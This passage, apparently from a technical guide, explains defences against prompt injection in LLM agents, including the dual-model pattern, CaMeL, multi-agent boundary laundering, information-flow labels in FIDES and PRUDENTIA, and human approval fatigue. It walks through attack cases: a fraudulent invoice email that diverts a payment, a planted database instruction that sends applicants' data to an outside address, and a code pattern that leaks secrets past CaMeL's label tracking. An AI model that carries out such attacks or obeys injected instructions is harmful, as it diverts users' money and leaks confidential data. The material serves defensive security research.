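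**Context minimisation** deletes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's question into a database search and then answer from the search results alone, so the customer can't use the question to trick the model into offering a discount. This protects against injections in the user's own message, including text pasted by accident, but the model can no longer tailor its answer to the wording of the question.

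The safety of a fixed plan depends on the tools it uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files using one command to find files and another to move them. An injection could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The researchers prefer to give each file to an isolated model that can only choose a category from a list. A malicious file could then end up in the wrong folder, but it couldn't change where other files go.

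### The dual-model pattern, step by step

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, added a third component, the controller, which is ordinary software that passes values between the two models. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice that arrived this morning, the pattern works like this:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner requests a search for the email and names the result `$EMAIL`. The controller runs the search and stores the email, but tells the planner only that `$EMAIL` now exists.
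3. The planner requests that the quarantined model extract the supplier, account and amount from `$EMAIL`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt.
4. The quarantined model returns three values. The controller stores them as `$SUPPLIER`, `$ACCOUNT` and `$AMOUNT`, again without showing them to the planner.
5. The planner requests a payment of `$AMOUNT` to `$SUPPLIER` at `$ACCOUNT`. The controller replaces the names with the stored values and sends the call to the payment tool.

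If the email also contains a command to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only return text, and the planner never receives that text.

Willison allowed the planner to see the quarantined model's output only when that model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that its answer is one of them. The controller hides any other output from the planner because it could contain a new injection.

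He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. A summary on the screen could also still trick the user into copying a block of encoded private data and pasting it into an attacker's website.

### CaMeL and plans written as programs

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with code-then-execute. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planner sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in the language Python. For the request to pay today's supplier invoices, the program might look roughly like this:

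```
for email in search_email(date = today, about = "invoice"):
    invoice = quarantined_model("Find supplier, account, amount", email)
    pay_invoice(invoice.supplier, invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It also tracks where each value came from and can check values against rules before a tool call, which the next section explains.

An email can't add a line to this program, but it can influence which actions run if the program contains alternatives. If the program pays urgent invoices today and the rest on Friday, a fraudster can get paid sooner by writing "urgent". Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker can only choose among actions that the planner wrote into the program, so each action has to be acceptable even when an attacker chooses it.

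The planner also has to write code to handle tool outputs it will never see. An ordinary agent can work out an output's structure by looking at it, but CaMeL needs a description of that structure in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description for every tool in their tests.

### Requests that depend on what the agent reads

How much an agent loses by hiding data from its planner depends on the request. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would solve it whatever the data contain. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the data, such as everything the inbox might hold, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of sequences that solve the task in state *d*. The task is data independent if

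⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*

so at least one sequence works in every state. The sequence can refer to unknown values by name, as the planner does with `$EMAIL`. If no sequence works in every state, the task is data dependent, and the planner has to learn something from the data. Four requests adapted from Costa and colleagues' examples show the difference:

| Request | Type | What the planner has to learn |
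|---|---|---|
| Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack | Data independent | Nothing, because it can pass the emails on by name |
| Summarise my three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague | Data independent | Nothing, because a quarantined model can write the summary |
| If one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar | Data dependent | Whether there is such a request |
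| Do the tasks due today in my to-do app | Data dependent | What the tasks are |

For the meeting, the quarantined model can answer yes or no. The planner can safely see that answer because an attacker may make it wrong but can't fit a command into it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants, and the planner passes them to the calendar by name.

The to-do list is harder to handle because its entries could call for any of the assistant's tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that CaMeL does not let tool results change the plan. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner read the list but then restricts what the planner may do. An agent can also ask the user to vouch for the list.

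Paying today's invoices is strictly a data-dependent task, since the number of payments depends on the inbox. But the loop in the program above handles any number of invoices, so the planner doesn't have to read them.

By Costa and colleagues' classification, 20 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark are data dependent. They make up 2 of the 40 office tasks and 2 of the 20 travel tasks, but 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 on Slack. (This is a broader category than the 6 tasks counted in the AgentDyn study.)

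Costa and colleagues also tested separation without any rules on tool calls, using GPT-4o. Of the injections they tried, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against an agent whose planner received only the names of untrusted results. However, the second agent completed only 38–57% of its tasks, depending on the setting, compared with 70–99% for the ordinary agent. It had no quarantined model, so it could pass text along but not summarise it or extract information from it. With o1, a stronger model, the same design completed considerably more tasks.

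### The right tool with the wrong account

When Costa and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's verdicts, they did not count attacks that changed only some text and not the sequence of tool calls. The invoice fraud needs only a text change. In step 4 of the walk-through, the quarantined model correctly reads account B from the email. The assistant makes exactly the calls the user wanted, but in step 5 the controller passes B to the payment tool, and 4,200 euros go to the attacker.

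Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity prevents untrusted data from changing which calls the plan contains or the logic that connects them, while data-flow security prevents it from manipulating the values those calls use. The dual-model pattern provides only control-flow integrity, and restricting the quarantined model's output doesn't add data-flow security. The controller could require `$ACCOUNT` to be a valid account number, which would keep out a hidden command, but it would still accept account B because that number is valid too.

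A wrong value can also be stored and used in a later request. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If the planner reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, an injection in it has another chance to change the plan. Their system, SPA, shows the planner only a description of what each stored item is. In tests without further checks, later requests still retrieved the stored item they needed in 95.4% of cases. A planner can therefore find Monday's invoice without reading it, but this does not correct an account number that an attacker has put in the invoice.

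Confidential data can also leak through values. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to verify a small example. In it, an agent reads its user's private notes and a stranger's email, gives both to a quarantined model to write a reply, and sends the reply to the stranger. The reply should depend only on the email, but an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes, and the agent then sends them as planned, with no extra tool call.

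A developer can reduce this risk by giving the quarantined model as little data as possible. If the model had received only the email, it could not have quoted the notes. The invoice assistant should also process one email at a time, as in map-reduce. Otherwise, a fraudulent email could change the account number that the model reports for another supplier's invoice.

The company still needs its rule that compares each account with the supplier register, because only that rule holds the payment to account B. But separation prevents the email from making the assistant forward correspondence or fetch a web address, even if nobody has written a rule against doing so.

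### When agents pass messages to each other

Some companies use an orchestrator agent to assign work to several specialist agents, which creates new routes for injection. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks sent in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2, and asked the system to message a colleague named Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants' details. They planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address as well.

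The database agent fetched the records, but neither its planner nor the orchestrator's saw them. The orchestrator's program had a quarantined model write the summary, then put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats any message from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email.

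Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. Willison had warned in 2023 that a model's output can pass on an injection, which stays dangerous however many models it goes through. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to some request if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

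The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction, and it can use the variables but not read their contents. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains material from a tool's output. The orchestrator would therefore pass "Send the summary to Julie on Slack" as the instruction and the summary itself as a variable.

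To measure the effect, the study divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack trials for each model and design. None of the designs had rules about the values in tool calls.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
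| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering. The full set of attacks came from an existing benchmark, so attacks adapted to the system or to GPT-5.5 might succeed more often.

Most of the loss in usefulness came from CaMeL itself. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent committed to a program before seeing the data. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar ones, and the orchestrator's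 program carried on with the wrong data.

The protection depends on the interpreter correctly tracking which values came from tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter can miss untrusted data's influence on a value when the data only determines which branch of a program runs. They also tested only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single agent above it, so the results may not apply to agents that exchange messages freely.

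If the company split its assistant into a mail agent and a payment agent, multi-CaMeL would keep the attacker's email out of the payment agent's instructions, but account B would still reach the payment agent as a variable. The interpreter tracks where each variable came from as it passes between agents, so a rule at the payment tool could hold any payment whose account number came from an email.

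## Labelling data and checking the labels before an action

A rule that puts a payment on hold if its account number came from an email works only if the software tracks where each number came from. Information-flow control does this by labelling data when the agent reads it and carrying the labels over to anything derived from that data. The mediator then checks the labels before each tool call. The method is much older than AI agents, and Costa and colleagues build on a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

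### Integrity and confidentiality

An integrity label shows whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Its rule, written T ⊑ U, is that trusted data may go anywhere untrusted data may go, but not the reverse.

When software combines pieces of data, it gives the result the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each original label, so T ⊔ U = U. A report the assistant writes from the supplier register and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted, even if most of it came from the register.

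A confidentiality label shows who may read the data. Here the two simplest values are public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high), with L ⊑ H and L ⊔ H = H. A company usually needs finer distinctions, so the label can instead list the permitted readers. The join is then the intersection of the lists. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl may read a price comparison, and that Ben, Carl and Dora may read a draft contract. The label of a summary of both is

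{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dora} = {Ben, Carl}

because Ana or Dora could learn something from the summary that came from a document they may not open.

Confidentiality labels also catch honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on the preview, the agent could have replied on its own.

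### Biba's integrity rule

In 1977 K. J. Biba set out rules to protect data from improper changes. Narisetty and colleagues apply these rules to agents by lowering a model to the untrusted level when it reads untrusted data. A model at that level may not authorise an action that requires trust.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes software that gives each computation a current label covering everything it has read. After the computation fetches a web page, its privileges drop to those of the page's source. This applies the rule that David C repeated, which is too strict for an assistant that pays invoices. Software can avoid this problem by labelling each value separately. A payment can then include an untrusted amount as long as the payee comes from a trusted record.

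### The check on a tool call

The mediator needs one label for the decision to make the call and one for each argument. Let ℓ be the label of the planner's context, meaning everything the planner had read when it chose the tool, and let ℓ₁ to ℓₙ be the labels of the call's *n* arguments. The policy sets a limit π for the context and limits π₁ to πₙ for the arguments. In the version given by Kolluri and colleagues, the mediator allows the call only if

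ℓ ⊑ π, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*

With lists of readers, the condition on an argument holds when everyone who would receive the data is on its list.

Kolluri and colleagues consider two policies sufficient for most purposes. *Trusted action*, which suits payments and deletions, requires a trusted context and trusted values for whichever arguments the policy names. *Permitted flow* applies to tools that send data out, and requires that every recipient be allowed to read what the tool sends. Under this policy, an injection might still get the assistant to email Ben, for example, but only with information that Ben may read.

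For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call that satisfies either policy. A user may have good reason to show a confidential file to someone new, and if the planner has read nothing untrusted, an injection can't have prompted the decision. Security researchers call this robust declassification. A company that wants more protection can require both policies, but the mediator will then also block disclosures the user intended.

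### How FIDES keeps the planner's context trusted

A basic planner with labels would lose the ability to pay as soon as it read an email. Costa and colleagues' FIDES avoids this with a version of the dual-model pattern that hides data selectively:

1. Code around each tool labels the results, field by field where it can. For an email, the arrival time recorded by the company's own mail server could be trusted, while the subject and body are untrusted.
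2. FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. If reading the field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees all other fields in full.
3. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES fills in the stored value together with its label, so the mediator can see that a trusted decision includes an untrusted argument.
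4. If the planner needs a fact from a variable, it can send a question to a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels of the planner's context and of everything the quarantined model read.
5. The planner can also inspect a variable, which adds its contents to the context. The context then takes on the variable's label, and the mediator may refuse later calls that it would otherwise have allowed.

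The label on an answer also records the answer's type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A policy can therefore let the planner take a consequential action even after reading an untrusted yes-or-no answer.

Even a one-bit answer can do harm if the question is badly chosen. If the planner relies on a yes-or-no answer about whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine, a false "yes" is enough for the fraud to succeed.

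### Account A, account B and a confidential summary

For the office assistant, the company can apply the trusted-action policy to the payment tool and require a trusted account number. The employee's request to pay the invoices is trusted, and FIDES keeps the text of the emails out of the planner's context. The mediator then checks the rest of the call:

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Label | Policy requires | Result |
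|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | The employee's request | Trusted | Trusted | Passes |
| Account B | The attacker's email | Untrusted | Trusted | Blocked |
| Account A | The supplier register | Trusted | Trusted | Passes |
| Amount | The email | Untrusted | Any label, up to 5,000 euros | Passes |

The policy can't require a trusted amount, because the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier. The spending limits from the earlier policy still apply.

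The assistant learns from the email which supplier to look up, and FIDES labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on everything that went into it, including the arguments. The lookup would therefore return account A labelled as untrusted. To avoid this, the company can make the quarantined model choose from the suppliers on the register, have ordinary code check that the answer is on the list, and relabel the answer as trusted. An attacker could still make the assistant pay the wrong supplier on the register, but could not make it pay account B. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses the same technique for a category that an agent reads from an email.

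The company should also keep its rule that compares each account with the register, because a label records where a number came from, not whether it is correct. If the assistant copied account A from a genuine invoice, the mediator would block the payment even though the number was right. A planning mistake could also pair one supplier with another supplier's registered account, and the wrong number would still be labelled as trusted.

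The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested would not have blocked the payment to account B, because its payment policy checked the label of the planner's context but not the labels of the payment's arguments. Their design can check those labels too, but a company has to switch this on for each argument that matters.

Permitted flow protects the summary of the price comparison and the draft contract. If an injection gets the assistant to email the summary to a supplier, the mediator blocks the email because only Ben and Carl may read the summary. But if the company requires only one of the two policies to be met, the summary can still go to the supplier when the planner's context is trusted, for example because the employee asked for it. To prevent this, the company has to require permitted flow in every case. Costa and colleagues also blocked outgoing messages that contained an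 untrusted link.

### Results on AgentDojo

In 2025 Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and o1, both models from 2024. With the policies on, none of the AgentDojo attacks they ran succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes, but the researchers checked them by hand and judged that none was real. One test, for example, counts a tool call as a success even if a policy blocked it. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planner could inspect an untrusted variable and then act on what it read.

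The policies prevented a lot of legitimate work too. The figures below are simple averages of the task completion rates in AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, without attacks:

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, no policies | 84% | 84% |
| Basic planner with labels and policies | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policies | 50% | 61% |

Under the same enforcement, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 more with o1. The stronger model, o1, was better at working with variables. On travel tasks, however, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41%, compared with 73% for the basic planner. Many of these tasks need only tools that the policies allowed even in an untrusted context, so hiding data brought little benefit. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies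 are meant to prevent. Kolluri and colleagues later improved on FIDES with PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes the labels and policies into account when planning.

No attack succeeded, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels were therefore bound to be right for those attacks. The test shows that enforcement works when the labels are correct, but not how well a company would label its own data.

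In 2026, Garby and colleagues reported a smaller loss of useful work. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks using GPT-5.2 with Randori's label checks on. When they ran CaMeL with the same model, CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 37.5% with them. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks.

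Randori achieves this partly by letting the planner mark some untrusted values as trusted. The planner has to do this when it writes the program, before it sees any outside data, so an injection can't influence the choice. Without this option, the completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%. But each exception removes a check, so if the program marks the account number from an invoice as trusted, account B passes the check.

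### Labels that spread too far

In an ordinary program, tracking software can follow a value as it moves through memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate text, so there may be no exact copy to follow. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the join of the labels of everything the model read. This never misses untrusted text that influenced the output, but it labels the output as untrusted even when the untrusted text had no effect on it.

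Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes that text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats tracking untrusted text as an unsolved problem. Labels can get lost when models rewrite text, and marking everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted could stop an agent from doing much of its useful work.

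Costa and colleagues mention a possible improvement that Siddiqui and others developed in 2024. Software works out which messages influenced a model's answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. The new answer needs only those messages' labels and is similar in quality to the first.

### What an agent reveals by its decisions

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two versions of the company's data that look the same to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. If the agent takes the same steps in both, the outsider must see the same results. Formally, let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data, and write *d*₁ =_L *d*₂ if two states of the data look identical to someone who can see only the public parts. Explicit secrecy requires that

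if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂)

This rules out copying a secret into an outgoing message. Because the definition holds the steps fixed, it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from which steps the agent chose. Such a leak is called an implicit flow. Suppose that only Ben and Carl may know whether the company is about to drop a supplier, and that an agent runs this program:

```
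if dropping_supplier:
    send_email(supplier, "Hello")
```

The word "Hello" is public, so a check on the message alone finds nothing wrong. But if the supplier knows how the program works, the email's arrival reveals the secret. One such email reveals only one bit, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one value from about a million.

An agent can leak information through its choice of actions even without an injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider asks an agent to tidy a shared document that mixes true and invented records about someone. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the outsider can tell which records are true because the agent leaves them in place. On an agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack extracted 34.7% of the protected items despite an existing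 defence that relied on a model's judgement.

The team's own defence, FlowSeal, reduced this to zero. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every call that writes or shares data, and a separate model, which doesn't see the conversation, compares the proposed change with the protected records. This can catch leaks that a check on copied text would miss, but it makes part of the check depend on a model again. Across all the tests, up to 3.3% of protected items still leaked.

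A stricter policy, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on anything an outsider can see, including which actions the agent takes. Under this policy, an assistant that had read the draft contract could no longer email any supplier during that task. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for FIDES, so they chose explicit secrecy as a compromise. They note that web browsers and other systems have done the same.

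CaMeL can track the influence of decisions as well as copied data, and it would block the two-line program above. But Garby and colleagues found that a slightly longer program gets past it. Adapted to the supplier example, it looks like this:

```
quiet = True
notify = True
if dropping_supplier:  quiet = False
if quiet:              notify = False
if notify:             send_email(supplier, "Hello")
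```

If the company is dropping the supplier, the third line sets `quiet` to false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `notify` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the company is keeping the supplier, `quiet` stays true, the fourth line sets `notify` to false, and no email goes out. In both cases `notify` reveals the secret under a public label, because CaMeL updates labels only for assignments that run.

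Garby and colleagues found another leak in the code around CaMeL's interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, but the retry code doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker could learn one bit of the secret per attempt and repeat this until they had all of it.

They therefore wrote a small programming language in which the entire agent runs, including any retries. The language stops a program that is about to change public data because of a secret. They used proof-checking software to verify that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference. Randori, which they wrote in this language, retries on simulated data until its program works, and only then runs the program on real data.

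The proof still allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes, so an observer may learn something from a run that stops. FIDES's guarantee also doesn't cover other side channels, such as the time an agent takes or the size of the data it sends over a network, both of which can depend on secrets. For an agent that pays invoices, a leaked bit is usually minor compared with a diverted payment. Such leaks would be more useful to an attacker who wants a password or news of an unannounced company takeover.

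### Wrong and missing labels

All of these checks depend on labelling data correctly when it enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues call this labelling the foundation of the approach and find it under-specified in every system they surveyed. For example, most designs treat whatever the user types as trusted, although the user may have pasted in text from a stranger's email.

A company can't trust a message's own statement of where it came from. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares such a statement to an email header, which an attacker can forge. The evidence has to come from outside the message, for example from a digital signature or an authenticated connection. Even then, authentication only shows that an email came from the supplier's mailbox, so a notice about account B will pass if a fraudster has broken into that mailbox.

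Many labels can come from existing records. FlowSeal takes its labels from information about who owns each record. For emails, Costa and colleagues infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, although someone may have shared the message more widely. Microsoft's labels for GitHub mark content from public projects as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted, but a private project may include a document that an outsider wrote.

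Developers also have to decide what happens when a label is missing. In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft said that the Agent Framework treated a tool without labels as trusted and public, so forgetting a label would have removed both protections. According to the framework's documentation, unlabelled tool output is untrusted by default but still public. That default is safer against injections, but if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the confidentiality check will let the salaries leave the company.

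Refusing an action when its label is missing stops attacks but also blocks some legitimate actions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on a defence for agents' stored notes. When 10% of the records of origin were missing, no attacks succeeded and the defence wrongly blocked about 11% of legitimate actions. With 20% missing, it wrongly blocked about 19%. Forged labels were more dangerous than missing ones. When 10% of the labels were forged to show that a user had confirmed something, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

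Correct labels don't help if the policy allows data to be sent to the wrong places. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tested a mediator that controls what agents may do with data they pass to one another. With narrow permissions, it stopped all 45 attacks. When the researchers added one external web address to the permissions for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and also removing the labels made no difference. The paper recommends taking labels only from trusted connectors, refusing to send unlabelled data outside, and asking for confirmation before adding a new external destination.

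Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might also relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a filter finds no injection in it, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee. This would be a serious mistake for the invoice assistant, because if the filter found no injection in the attacker's email, the mediator would accept account B as a trusted number.

Accounts staff can make the same mistake by hand. If they believe the email and copy account B into the supplier register, the system will trust the number because of where it is stored. Both the label check and the comparison with the register will then allow the 4,200 euro payment.

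## Deciding when a person must approve

Rules and labels work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. But suppose the organiser of a trade fair emails the company a list of ten things to do before the event, such as registering staff, sending a logo and booking a stand. An employee tells the office assistant to do everything on the list. The employee has named no tools or recipients, so the assistant has to work out what to do from text written outside the company.

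A rule can hold a payment to account B because the company has a supplier register to compare it with. The company has no similar record of what a trade fair may ask of exhibitors. Rules written before the assistant reads the list would be too loose or too strict, and an attacker could influence rules that a model wrote after reading it. Labels show only that the list came from outside, so a policy that requires a trusted context would block a genuine list as well as a forged one.

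The system doesn't know whether the employee wants these ten things done, and existing systems usually ask. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be secured. Asking also gives the attacker a chance to deceive the employee into approving.

### Approving actions or endorsing data

The assistant can ask the user to approve a single proposed action or to endorse a piece of data. When the user endorses data, the software relabels it from untrusted to trusted, so the planner can read it and still take consequential actions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email contains a ten-item to-do list, each item requiring an action that the policy allows only in a trusted context. The user can approve the ten actions one by one or endorse the email once.

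Endorsing is quicker but riskier. The employee judges the text before seeing what the assistant will do with it, and the new label covers the whole email, including anything hidden from human readers. Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item telling the assistant to send the contracts folder to an outside address. After endorsement, the confidentiality labels in Kolluri and colleagues' policy wouldn't stop this, because the context would still count as trusted. With separate approvals, the employee would at least see a request to send that folder to that address, though perhaps after clicking through ten harmless ones.

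*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats an instruction such as "follow this recipe" as authorising whatever the recipe calls for, within the scope the user delegated. That scope must be specified for the software to enforce it. The software can show the employee the exact text it will relabel, and relabel only the list. Rules that don't depend on labels, such as the comparison with the supplier register, should still apply afterwards.

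Some endorsements don't need a person. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a component that never sees the untrusted value and uses trusted sources to work out what it should be. Ordinary code then checks whether the two match. An attacker can make the check fail but can't change the expected value. Accounts staff follow the same principle when they phone a supplier on a number they already have, because the number in an email might be the fraudster's. The trade fair list, however, has no trusted source to compare with.

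### Counting how often a person has to step in

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. They run the agent on *n* harmless tasks, count the actions in each that the policy would not allow without a person, and assume that the person says yes. If *v*ᵢ is the count for task *i*, then

number of interventions = Σ *v*ᵢ, over the tasks that the agent completes

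TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*ᵢ ≤ *k*) / *n*

The task completion rate TCR@k is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals. If an agent completes two tasks alone, completes a third with three approvals and fails a fourth, its approval count is three, its TCR@0 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%. The approval count can make a weak agent look good because it leaves out failed tasks, so it should be reported alongside TCR. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since compared defences for browser agents in *SPIDES* by the tasks completed with at most eight approvals.

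Kolluri and colleagues use these measures to argue that earlier studies overstated how much mediation reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. Those studies compared the tasks a protected agent completed without human help to all the tasks an unprotected agent completed. But products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve consequential actions, so the studies in effect assumed unlimited human help for the unprotected agent.

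In their tests with GPT-5 on the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES, the label-based agent from the previous section, completed 57.1% of tasks without human approval. A basic agent completed 35.1% without approval and 72.3% when a person approved every consequential action.

This argument is persuasive for a company whose staff would otherwise approve everything. A company that would otherwise let an unprotected agent run without asking gains security by adding the policy, but its agent completes fewer tasks. Approvals can also catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as misreading a request, which label checks can't. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that information-flow control can replace a person only for security purposes.

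### An agent that plans around the policy

FIDES can cause unnecessary interventions because its planner doesn't know the policy. It may read an untrusted email it could have passed on by name, and then find that its next action needs approval. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to avoid this:

1. The description of each tool tells the planner which policy applies to it, and the planner keeps track of the label on its own context.
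2. Before opening a variable that holds untrusted data, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it intends to take afterwards.
3. If those actions require a trusted context, the planner can ask the user to endorse the data.
4. If they don't, the planner can open the data without asking. Its context then becomes untrusted, so the software opens all the other variables too, since hiding them no longer helps.

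In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. PRUDENTIA opened the calendar entries and the email without asking for endorsement, because it only had to report their contents. When it proposes an action that breaks the policy, ordinary software requires a person to review it, so an injection can't prevent the review by manipulating the model.

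The table gives averages over repeated runs of AgentDojo:

| Model | Tasks completed without help, FIDES | Tasks completed without help, PRUDENTIA | Interventions, FIDES | Interventions, PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

In the paper's main results, which are for o3-mini and o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. The gains were much larger with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures. Kolluri and colleagues explain that models trained to reason before answering, unlike GPT-4o, cope better with variables and labels. The extra planning also raised the average cost of a banking task with GPT-4o to 3.9 cents, compared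 with 1.5 cents for FIDES.

On WASP, a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, PRUDENTIA needed no interventions and no attack succeeded. The basic agent needed between one and four approvals per task on average, and attacks diverted it in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written, so the result is weak evidence about requests like the trade fair list.

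The AgentDojo tests also assumed that a person would refuse every action an injection had caused.

### How carefully people review requests

Many permission prompts in a row lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

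Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee would. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, whose automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

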